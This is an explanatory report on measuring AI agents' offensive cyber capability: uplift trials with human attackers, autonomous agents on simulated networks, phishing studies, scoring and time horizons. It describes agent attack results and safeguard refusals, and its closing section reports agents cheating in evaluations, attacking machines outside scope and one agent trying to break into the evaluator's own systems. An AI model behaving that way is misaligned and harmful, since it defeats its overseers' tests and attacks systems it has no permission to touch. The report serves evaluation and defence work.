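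NIST asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its draft guidance for tests of this kind. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response from researchers at Princeton, draws on more than 500 test runs of 14 models. It argues that accuracy alone isn't enough and that evaluators should treat reliability as a separate goal. In cyber exercises, how much reliability matters depends on whether an agent is attacking or defending. A criminal with 1,000 targets can do very well with an agent that succeeds one time in five, but a bank can't use a defensive agent that wrongly shuts down payments one day in five.

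The organisers also have to decide how much computing the attacker may use. AISI limits its short tasks to 2.5 million tokens each so that it can compare models from different months, but it acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do. It allows up to 100 million tokens on its ranges and thinks a higher limit would probably improve the results further. Rodriguez and colleagues gave their model only 30 commands per puzzle, far too few to show what a patient attacker could achieve.

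A good budget reflects what a real attacker could pay. Black-market sellers of stolen AI access charge between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, according to Help Net Security's account of the Google report, so 100 million tokens would cost a criminal between $10 and $2,500. Even at the top price and a 20 percent success rate, a successful break-in would cost $12,500 on average, which a small gang could afford. Criminals who break into a company's cloud account can use its AI services for free, and some victims have incurred charges of more than $100,000 in a day.

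If the organisers give an agent a generous budget and log its progress throughout, they can see how far it would have got on any smaller budget, as long as it doesn't know its limit and pace itself to fit. Human attackers need a budget in hours, and novices with and without AI should get the same one.

Finally, the test material has to stay secret. A model may have read the solution to a published puzzle during its training, so success on that puzzle doesn't prove it could solve a new one. Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 puzzles that their supplier had never published. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has started a programme that tests models on blind datasets. Agents may also search for the answers during the test, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, so the solutions shouldn't be on any machine the agents could reach.

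Engineers who spend a month improving a scaffold on one network will fit it to that network's quirks, even without meaning to, and its score there will overstate how well it would do elsewhere. They should work on practice networks, and the organisers should reserve several others for the final measurement.

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check the results. The organisers can publish their methods and measures from the start, let an independent reviewer inspect the hidden networks, and release each network once they stop using it.

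## Measuring how much AI lowers the skill an attacker needs

Brundage and colleagues wanted red teams to find out how much skill an attack requires. A programme can quantify skill in several ways, and the result depends on the method. Suppose the organisers give volunteers a copy of the credit union's network and ask them to reach the payments database.

The simplest measure is the success rate at each level of experience. If 60 percent of professionals succeed without AI but only 5 percent of beginners do, the attack takes skill. If AI raises the beginners' rate to 40 percent, the attack takes much less skill. The organisers have to define the levels first. AISI, for example, uses a scale from "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst who knows little about security, to expert.

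Time to success is also useful, but it leaves out everyone who failed. If ten slow beginners finish with AI's help instead of giving up, the average time may rise even though AI helped everybody. Another measure is expert hours replaced, the time a professional would need to do what the AI did. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm Lyptus Research tested its tasks with ten security professionals and found that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours.

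The organisers can also add up what the attacker spends on AI, tools and hired help, or count the hints the attacker needs. Hints work like the leg-ups in a bank's red team test. Someone who gets in after one hint is closer to a real threat than someone who needs four.

### Measuring effort before AI

Security engineers call the effort needed to defeat a defence its work factor. They can calculate it for encryption. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so a machine that tries a billion a second needs about 18 minutes to try them all, and each extra bit doubles the time. They have no such formula for a company network, because a break-in may depend on whether the attacker notices one forgotten server.

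In the early 1990s, researchers in Gothenburg and London tried to measure the effort an attack takes by watching people attack a real system. In *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993) argued that time alone was the wrong measure, since a year without attacks does not show that a system is secure. They defined effort as a mixture of the attacker's education, skill, experience, time, money and other resources. A system's security would then be the probability that it survives a given amount of effort, much as a machine's reliability is the probability that it runs for a given time without failing.

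Olovsson and colleagues chose as their target 22 workstations and a file server that other people were using for ordinary work, with no planted weaknesses. They wanted 10 to 15 attackers and chose final-year computer engineering students who also worked with computers in their spare time. They picked students of similar ability because they didn't know how to combine skill and time in one number. Each student had an ordinary user's account. An experimenter monitored the attacks and ruled on doubtful cases.

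Based on these experiments, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) hypothesised in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* that an attacker goes through three phases. In the learning phase, successes are rare. In the standard phase, the attacker uses known methods and breaks in much more often. Once those methods run out, the attacker has to invent new ones in the innovative phase, and successes become rare again.

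During the standard phase, the times between break-ins followed an exponential distribution, so the chance of a break-in during the next hour was the same however long the attacker had already waited. If break-ins come every four hours on average, the probability of no break-in for t hours is e^(−t/4), which is about 14 percent for an eight-hour day.

*A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* later analysed the intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years, and found that a log-normal distribution, which allows for more very long gaps, fitted significantly better than this formula. But it measured the time between detected intrusions, including periods when nobody may have been trying, whereas the student data counted only time spent attacking.

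The three phases are more useful for studying AI than the formula is. A chatbot might shorten a beginner's learning phase, speed up a competent attacker's standard phase, or help an expert invent something, but a single success rate mixes these three effects.

Nobody has found a satisfactory single number for the effort an attack takes. Sandia's *Red Team Metrics v1.0* (2008), from a US national laboratory, lists six classes of security metric, one of which covers the capabilities and commitment that an attack requires. MITRE's *Characterizing Effects on the Cyber Adversary* treats "adversary work factor" as an incomplete way to describe what defences do to attackers. That seems fair, since a good alarm can expose intruders without making their work any harder. Recent trials mostly sort people by skill and report several results for each group instead of a single number.

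### A trial with 157 people

Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND ran a randomised trial, commissioned by AISI, of AI's effect on less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports that half of the 157 participants had AI tools. They used leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants were grouped by skill, from novices to technical people, some of whom had a background in security.

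The tasks formed three attack chains, in which each step led to the next: network operations, breaking into an operating system, and finding and exploiting a software flaw. Participants had eight hours for the two harder chains, but nearly all failed to complete them, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster.

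These differences were generally not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect a moderate effect within one tier, so AI may still have made a difference. If each group had 39 novices, and 30 percent finished the easy chain without AI and 48 percent with it, the 95 percent interval for the gain would run from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 39. That range includes both no effect and a success rate more than twice as high. By the sample-size formula for comparing two success rates, reliably detecting an 18-point gain would take 115 novices in each group, or 230 in total, while the whole trial had 157 people.

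The failures on the harder chains are stronger evidence. If 78 people with AI all attempted a chain and failed, that would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a success rate above 4 percent for similar people with the same tools and time limit.

The novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills and a reason to keep going but helped them less after that. This is consistent with chatbots mainly shortening the learning phase that Jonsson and Olovsson described.

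Refusals also slowed down about a fifth of the AI group considerably. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards. That suits a company that wants to know what its public product does for a beginner, but it understates what the same beginner could do with a model that doesn't refuse.

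### Who gains most

The larger gains for novices in RAND's trial were uncertain, and other evidence about who benefits is mixed. Some of it comes from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking contest with 36 challenges, run by Hack The Box, which sells security training. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that 73 percent of the 120 teams using AI agents solved at least one challenge, against 46 percent of the 958 human-only teams. Overall, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams, but among the top 5 percent of teams it was only 1.69 times as high, and the best human team beat the best AI team.

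Measured by success rate, weaker teams gained more from AI. But Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same contest. Much of the disagreement probably comes from whether teams are compared on success rates or on solving times. Among the strongest teams, those with AI finished challenges several times faster, but across all the teams that solved something, those with AI were slightly slower.

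Neither reading establishes that AI caused the difference, because the organisers didn't assign AI to teams at random. A weak team that has set up its own AI agent may know more than a weak team that hasn't.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) helps explain why beginners' results vary so much. Experts at a live contest wrote detailed prompts, while many novices wrote vague ones and repeated them, hoping for a better answer. But some people with little or no contest experience used the AI to learn the concepts they were missing, then solved challenges they couldn't otherwise have attempted.

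Criminals' online conversations suggest that beginners had gained little from AI by early 2026. Hughes, Collier and Thomas studied 97,895 underground forum threads posted after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and read 3,203 of them closely. According to Rediff's *Why AI Hasn't Revolutionised Cybercrime Yet* (2026), they found that AI coding assistants mostly helped people who were already skilled. CoinGeek's *AI tools used for spam, not cybercrime* explains that low-skilled users tend to rely on ready-made scripts, which already work well.

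A beginner without AI still has the internet and other people's tools, so a trial that denied these to its control group would make AI look more useful than it is. The forum evidence is also incomplete, because a criminal who has found a profitable use for AI has good reason not to post about it, and most of the threads date from before AI agents became capable.

### From chatbots to agents

RAND's results went out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person only had to step in when a process hung.

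Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that novices and fairly advanced users had failed to carry out a few months earlier. They think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people will be able to exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

However, the study included no novices. RAND's researchers wrote the prompts, and they knew what a solution looked like and when a process had hung. A real beginner might get stuck installing the agent, misread a result or choose a target that can't be attacked this way. But these obstacles are probably small, because the prompts were simple and a beginner can ask a chatbot how to install the agent.

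The cause of the improvement is less clear, because the models were newer and the AI also ran the tools itself instead of advising a person. Testing the same model both ways would separate the two causes. Either way, when an agent can finish a task alone, measuring how much AI helps a beginner is less informative than counting the things the beginner still has to do, such as choosing a target, restarting a stuck process or deciding which result to believe.

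One model also used progress that an earlier model had left on the target, which saved time and money. This is a realistic danger for an organisation that cleans up only part of a break-in, but in an experiment it makes the later model look more capable than it is.

The challenges were also passive, with nobody trying to stop the attack. Sperisen and colleagues say that such tests may be close to saturation and that future ones will probably need active defenders.

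### Professionals against an agent on a live network

A university network is a harder test than a puzzle because its machines were not built to be solved. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten professionals with several AI agents on a live network of about 8,000 machines. The network belonged to Stanford's computer science department, according to *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* (Jones, 2025). Each professional received $2,000 and a student-level account, and was asked to work for at least ten hours.

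The researchers built their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervisor model assigns work to any number of sub-agents and a separate module checks each finding before submission. They ran two versions, one using GPT-5 throughout and the other using a mixture of models as supervisor and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents.

Each finding earned between 1 point (informational) and 8 points (critical) for severity, plus points for technical complexity. If D is the difficulty of detecting a flaw and E the difficulty of exploiting it, a tester earned D + E complexity points for exploiting it and D − 0.2E for only confirming that it existed. For example, a high-severity flaw (5 points) with D = 4 and E = 5 would earn 14 points in total if exploited and 8 if only confirmed. This scoring rewards difficult work, although an easy way in would serve a criminal just as well.

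The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS came second with 95.2 points, behind a professional with 111.4 and ahead of one with 90. Nine of the eleven findings it submitted (82 percent) were valid. Its ranking doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, since it would still be second on severity points alone and third on complexity points or the number of valid findings.

The study's abstract gives a cost of $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" and $60 for a professional, but the version that came second cost $59 an hour. The $18 version came seventh, and five of its eleven findings were invalid. It still beat half of the professionals.

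Other scaffolds did worse. OpenAI's Codex stopped after 17 minutes, Claude Code and another agent refused the task, and one more stalled and found nothing. Claude Code was running Claude Sonnet 4, which never refused inside ARTEMIS, so a refusal in one scaffold is weak evidence that the model will refuse in another.

ARTEMIS's mistakes were often ones that a person would avoid. It reported logging in with default passwords after the server answered "200 OK", when the server had sent it back to the login page. It also missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found in a remote-control console, because the console had a graphical interface and ARTEMIS worked through text commands. In one case, working through text commands helped it. An old Dell server used encryption so outdated that modern browsers wouldn't load its page, so the professionals gave up, while ARTEMIS set its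 command-line tool to ignore the problem and got in.

Lin and colleagues then took four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the GPT-5 version hints at five levels of detail. The agent found each flaw at least once, and it found one of the four when the only hint was the machine's name. Its main difficulty was working out where to look, which suggests that an attacker with a little expertise could make an agent like this much more effective.

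A researcher watched the agents at all times, and someone in the university's IT department watched the network. The researchers could end a run by killing the agent's process, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection. The rules forbade anything that might lock accounts, interrupt a service or damage data. No participant, human or AI, went out of scope, and the university fixed every flaw before the study came out.

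The ten-hour limit was much shorter than a normal penetration test, which lasts one or two weeks. It probably hurt the best professionals most, since they tended to use each weakness to get deeper into the network, while ARTEMIS submitted it and moved on. But a longer test would also have suited an agent that doesn't tire. According to Jones, whose company sells AI security testing, only ARTEMIS was still submitting findings after eight and a half hours. The limit also didn't affect everyone equally, because the winning professional had studied the network before receiving a machine to work from.

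A bigger problem is that the IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions they would normally have blocked. This helped everyone, but probably helped ARTEMIS more, because it ran up to eight sub-agents at once and agents tend to leave warning signs on defended networks. Its second place is therefore good evidence that it could find flaws, but not that it could have got past a blue team.

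The sample of ten people and one network was too small for statistical tests, and a single extra finding could have moved ARTEMIS to third. The study measures how much expert work AI can replace, and its evidence on that is fairly strong, because in ten hours ARTEMIS found more valid flaws than eight of the ten professionals. The study included no beginners, so it doesn't show how well one would have done with the same software.

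### Deceiving people

The Stanford rules also banned phishing. The professionals found a flaw in a mail server that let anyone send properly signed university email, but they were not allowed to use it to fool staff. Brundage and colleagues had specifically asked for tests of social engineering, which require a different kind of trial that measures what recipients do.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) divided 101 people into four groups and sent each group a different kind of phishing email. Ordinary phishing emails got 12 percent of recipients to click a link. Emails by human experts got 54 percent, as did emails that an AI wrote after researching each recipient online. A person's help with the AI's emails raised the figure only to 56 percent.

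The gap between ordinary and personalised emails is too large to be due to chance. The tie between AI and experts is less certain, because with about 25 people in each group, the true rates could differ by up to 28 percentage points in either direction.

Other comparisons suggest that AI has improved at phishing relative to people. In IBM's *AI vs. human deceit* (2023), Stephanie Carruthers reports a test in which 14 percent of employees clicked on an email written by her team of professional social engineers and 11 percent on one written by AI. Her team usually needed about 16 hours to prepare such an email, while the AI needed five minutes. *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025*, by the security training company Hoxhunt, reports that the company's AI was 31 percent less effective than its human red teamers in 2023 but 24 percent more effective by March 2025. Hoxhunt sells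 protection against such emails, so it has an interest in the result, though the direction agrees with the other tests. All three tests used models much weaker than those of late 2026.

Click rates from different trials can't be compared directly. The experts' emails had a click rate of 54 percent in one test and 14 percent in another, because the recipients, the messages and the amount of personal research all differed. The trials also don't show whether a beginner using AI would do as well, because experienced people built the AI systems and wrote the instructions. To find out, organisers would have to ask beginners to write messages with and without AI, then send both sets to similar recipients.

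Consent is the hardest part of a phishing trial. People who know they are in one look out for phishing, so their click rate is too low, but people who don't know haven't agreed to be deceived. An employer can authorise a test on its staff, but employees who fear for their jobs aren't in a good position to object.

A reasonable compromise is to ask volunteers to agree to receive misleading emails over several months, as part of a study of online behaviour, without telling them when or what kind. Volunteers would still be a little more suspicious than usual, but equally so in each group, so the comparison would mostly hold. They should also consent to the collection of facts about their lives, which an AI needs to personalise an email. The link should lead to a harmless page that never asks for a password, and the organisers should explain the deception afterwards and let people withdraw their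 data. An ethics board should rule out cruel messages, such as a fake redundancy notice, even though criminals send them.

### Running an uplift trial

Putting these lessons together gives a procedure for a trial with people on an isolated network:

1. Measure skill with a short test before the trial. Lin and colleagues relied on the professionals' own accounts of their experience, which is acceptable for choosing experts but too crude for separating novices from near-novices. Test how well people use AI too, since that varies separately.
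2. Assign people to groups at random within each skill level, so that each group has the same mix. Three groups are better than two: one with no AI, one with a chatbot, and one with an agent that runs tools. Everyone should have the internet and the ready-made tools that a real beginner would use.
3. Keep the model versions fixed until the last participant has finished. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who had worked on such trials and recommend shared task libraries and versioned infrastructure. If the developer will provide a model without refusals, a further group can use it under stricter supervision, which separates the model's ability from its safeguards.
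4. Log every prompt, answer and command. The logs show whether a person failed because the model refused, because it gave bad advice or because the person ignored good advice. In biology, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the conversations from an earlier laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only thing that had held novices back. Logs can also reveal people in the control group who used AI anyway.
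5. Score partial progress. If the attack has eight steps and nobody completes it, a trial that records only complete successes learns nothing about AI, whereas one that records steps might find that novices reach step two without AI and step five with it. Record people who run out of time as "more than eight hours" instead of dropping them, and offer hints in a fixed order so that the number each person needs is comparable.
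6. In the agent group, record every time the person does something that the agent couldn't have done without them. If most people only type the goal and wait, the skill that the attack requires is close to zero, whatever the success rate of the other groups.
7. Restore the network after each person, and run the agents alone on the same tasks whenever a much stronger model comes out. That costs little. RAND's second study cost less than $20 in AI use, and it overturned the practical conclusion of a trial that had taken five months.

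## Measuring what AI attackers can do on their own

When an agent can finish an attack without help, the skill of the person who started it hardly matters, and evaluators can test the agent by itself. They put it on a cyber range, give it a goal, and let it work until it succeeds, gives up or uses up its budget. Much of the public evidence comes from AISI, which reported in December 2026 that two models had broken into a range where nobody had planted a way in.

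### Scoring an attack

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines on four subnets (separate sections of the network). The attack is a sequence of 32 steps that starts when an intruder has just got inside. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

The simplest score is the share of runs that complete all 32 steps. It can't distinguish between two models that never finish, even if one gets much further, so AISI also counts the steps completed in each run.

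An average number of steps can also mislead, because a few complete runs can raise it. When AISI first tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model completed the range in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18, and most of its lead over Opus 4.6 came from the complete runs.

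Steps also differ in difficulty, and the builders choose where each one starts and ends. If they had split the theft of a password into three steps, every model that stole it would have scored two points higher. AISI therefore marks significant progress along the chain with named milestones. On a copy of the credit union's network, useful milestones would be running a command on the loan officer's computer, reaching the file server and opening the payments database.

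Tokens, cost and hours measure the resources a run uses. AISI plots the steps completed against the tokens used, up to its limit of 100 million. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the token limit ended the run. If it flattens early, the model got stuck, though the curve doesn't show why. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

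Models went from failing AISI's early ranges to finishing them within a few months. AISI first tried seven models on two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, and none finished either. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes Cooling Tower as an industrial control system. After Mythos Preview's first completions in April, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs.

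The two versions of Mythos Preview had only ten runs each, so the gap between them could be luck. Luck is much less likely to explain why no earlier model had any completions and each new one had several.

### A network with no planted way in

On both of those ranges, the builders had put in the weaknesses the agent needed, so a way through was guaranteed. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a range without that guarantee, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

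Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes the range's design. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research and has three separate Windows login systems, for its offices, network management and research. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software runs on the machines.

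Each agent started on a machine that was connected to the network and had hacking tools, but it had no login. AISI gave the agents no guidance beyond their goal, which was to recover the stored hash of the research system's administrator password. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows an intruder can often log in with the hash itself.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. An unrelated fault cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short.

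GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At that speed, an agent that started on the credit union's network at 10 pm would finish at 3:18 am.

The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, so its true success rate on this network is unlikely to be below 78 percent. These attempts don't measure what share of company networks the model could break into.

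AISI was as impressed by how the models worked as by the result. According to its technical report, they formed and tested hypotheses about the hardened services, combined what they had learned on different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on knowledge of cryptography and the inner workings of Windows and network protocols. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges, perhaps partly because planted weaknesses require less research.

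### What the Zero Energy result leaves out

The most important gap is that security software ran automatically, but no person or AI read its alerts or responded to them. In the grid of attackers and defences, this is an AI alone against automated tools, which did not stop it. AISI's runs don't show whether a night analyst would have noticed something over 15 hours.

The models also started from a better position than AISI had intended. A fault in the range's router let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services, including the machines that control logins, without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. AISI calls this a position of "assumed compromise". It resembles a leg-up in a European red team test, but the agents still had no login and the help was unplanned. The result is therefore much weaker evidence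 about whether a model can get into a network than about what it can do once inside.

AISI had also switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that keeps login secrets away from other programs, because it didn't work well on a simulated machine running inside another one. The goal was to steal a login secret, so this may have removed a real obstacle. The machines lacked patches released since September 2026, which might have closed a route that the models used, though many companies are further behind on updates than that.

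Other differences from real companies probably made the range harder to attack. It had none of the old, forgotten servers or staff open to deception that helped the red team in the credit union's test. It was also small and had no cloud services, which most organisations use, so the models had fewer places to look for a mistake. Without cloud services, AISI couldn't measure the models' skill at attacking cloud accounts.

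AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes too that it had disabled the models' cyber safeguards.

The NCSC published its own reading of the result on the same day in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), under the name of Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Haigh as saying that the result does not prove that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today", and gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He still thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

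That judgement is reasonable, because the NCSC regularly sees networks less secure than Zero Energy. But nobody has measured the share, which depends heavily on how many organisations have someone reading the alerts. AISI plans to strengthen the range's isolation and to run it from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, which would separate the two things the router fault mixed together.

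### Attacks on real products

A range is a simulation, so evaluators also test agents on real products. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, did this for GPT-6 Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. Its FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

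Irregular sorted the challenges by how hard it expected them to be. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the "Easy" challenges, 30 percent of the "Medium" and 39 percent of the "Hard". GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, solved 14, 15 and 17 percent. Neither solved any in the top class, "Elite". In the three lower classes, expected difficulty was a poor predictor of the models' success rates.

GPT-6 Astra found several zero-day flaws. The most serious was in the latest version of a widely used open-source database, and the model wrote an exploit that let an attacker who could reach the server over the network run commands on it. The model also found a flaw in the part of a common browser that runs JavaScript. Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox, which confines a hacked page, so a real attacker would need a second flaw to escape it. On an up-to-date phone, the model found that an app with permission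 only to read text messages could also change or delete them. Irregular is reporting all the flaws to the makers and has withheld the technical details.

Irregular also ran longer, multi-stage attack scenarios, in which the average success rate rose from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra. On its short tasks in evasion (getting past security tools and detection), Sol scored 51 percent and Astra 52 percent. This matters for interpreting Zero Energy because the newer model was much better at finding and exploiting flaws but hardly better at evasion, which it would need on a network with alert defenders.

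Irregular concludes that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI calls Zero Energy a hardened network, yet the same model solved it every time. The two findings are probably compatible, because even a well-defended network gives an attacker several machines and the connections between them to try, while a single hardened product offers far fewer openings.

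### Time horizons

Two or three ranges are too few to measure how fast AI attackers are improving, so AISI uses a large set of short, self-contained tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or exploiting a flaw in a website. From the results, it calculates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

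The evaluators first give each task a length. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the others. The model then attempts every task, and the evaluators work out how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering, fits a curve of this kind:

P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time t. The model succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, and k sets how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model with fitted values of h = 2 hours and k = 1 would succeed on 80 percent of half-hour tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its horizon is two hours at 50 percent success but only half an hour at 80 percent, so a horizon means little without its success rate.

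AISI focuses on an 80 percent success rate. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed at that rate on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's set and the model can use up to 2.5 million tokens on each.

AISI measures the speed of progress by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, or a factor of 2.8 a year. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or a factor of 5.9 a year. Over two years, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about two hours at the first rate and more than nine hours at the second.

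The trend is based on so few models that a single unusual one could distort it. AISI tested this by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's data on software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. Lyptus Research found 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder. Lyptus used a success rate of 50 percent and a budget of 2 million tokens, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with AISI's. The three groups used different tasks, but all found a doubling time of between four and six months, counting only the period since 2024 for Lyptus.

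Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did far better than either of AISI's trends predicted. AISI could not say whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and its tasks were no longer hard enough to tell. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. A fitted curve can only locate the limit of a model's ability if the model fails some tasks, so the upper margins of error for these two models are very wide.

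Horizons also depend on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. This is true on average, but AISI points out that models struggle with some tasks that are quick for people and easily complete others that people find hard. Irregular's difficulty classes had the same problem. A model with a three-hour horizon may therefore not be able to do every task that takes a security professional three hours.

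### Why a score can be too low

A token limit can make an agent look weaker than it is. Signs of this are a success rate that is still rising at the limit, or runs that end in the middle of useful work. GPT-5.5 did not always solve the last of AISI's six longest tasks within 2.5 million tokens, but solved it on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

A fixed token limit also makes progress look slower than it is, because recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. But without a limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Evaluators can publish two results, one at the fixed limit to compare models and one at a much higher limit to estimate what an attacker could do.

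A weak scaffold also makes a model look less capable than it is. Evaluators can spot this when the same model scores much higher with different software around it, as Claude Sonnet 4 did at Stanford. AISI uses a simple scaffold for its short tasks to keep the results comparable, and says that this understates what the models can do. Evaluators should also read the failed runs. For example, an agent that finds a password, forgets it and searches for it again needs better memory more than better hacking skills.

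When a test becomes too easy, it stops showing differences between models, so a cluster of scores near 100 percent is a sign that evaluators need harder tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved two and a half times as many FrontierCyber challenges as the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but their scores on Irregular's short network attack tasks were close, at 100 and 94 percent.

### Why a score can be too high

Scores obtained with the safeguards off overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the same model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, in tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusal rates don't easily translate into success rates for whole attacks. An attacker can rephrase a refused request many times, but a break-in needs a long series of useful answers, and OpenAI more closely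 monitors accounts it considers risky. The most direct check is to test the model on the same range with the safeguards on and off, and publish both success rates.

Testing without safeguards is still worthwhile because criminals may bypass them, and because a later model without safeguards may be just as capable.

It is harder to see when a model remembers a solution from its training. The typical sign is a high score on old, public tasks and a much lower one on new tasks of the same kind. *GPT-6 Astra*, a post by the technology company noze, reports that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, but 39 percent on a version rebuilt from flaws published in the previous three months. Memory may explain part of the gap, though the newer flaws may also be harder. Evaluators could separate the two explanations by timing human experts on both sets.

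Agents also sometimes cheat in evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside a task's scope, or breaking its rules, to reach the goal by a shortcut. AISI had a language model read the full record of each run, including the agent's reasoning, and flag suspicious actions. It checked this monitor against cases that people had found by hand. Every model AISI analysed tried to cheat in some runs. The rate was 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Because the monitor misses some cases, the true rates may be higher.

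The agents commonly searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, or probed the test software for the answer. AISI had set up one task wrongly, making it impossible to solve. An agent kept trying, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. This set off a security alert, and AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

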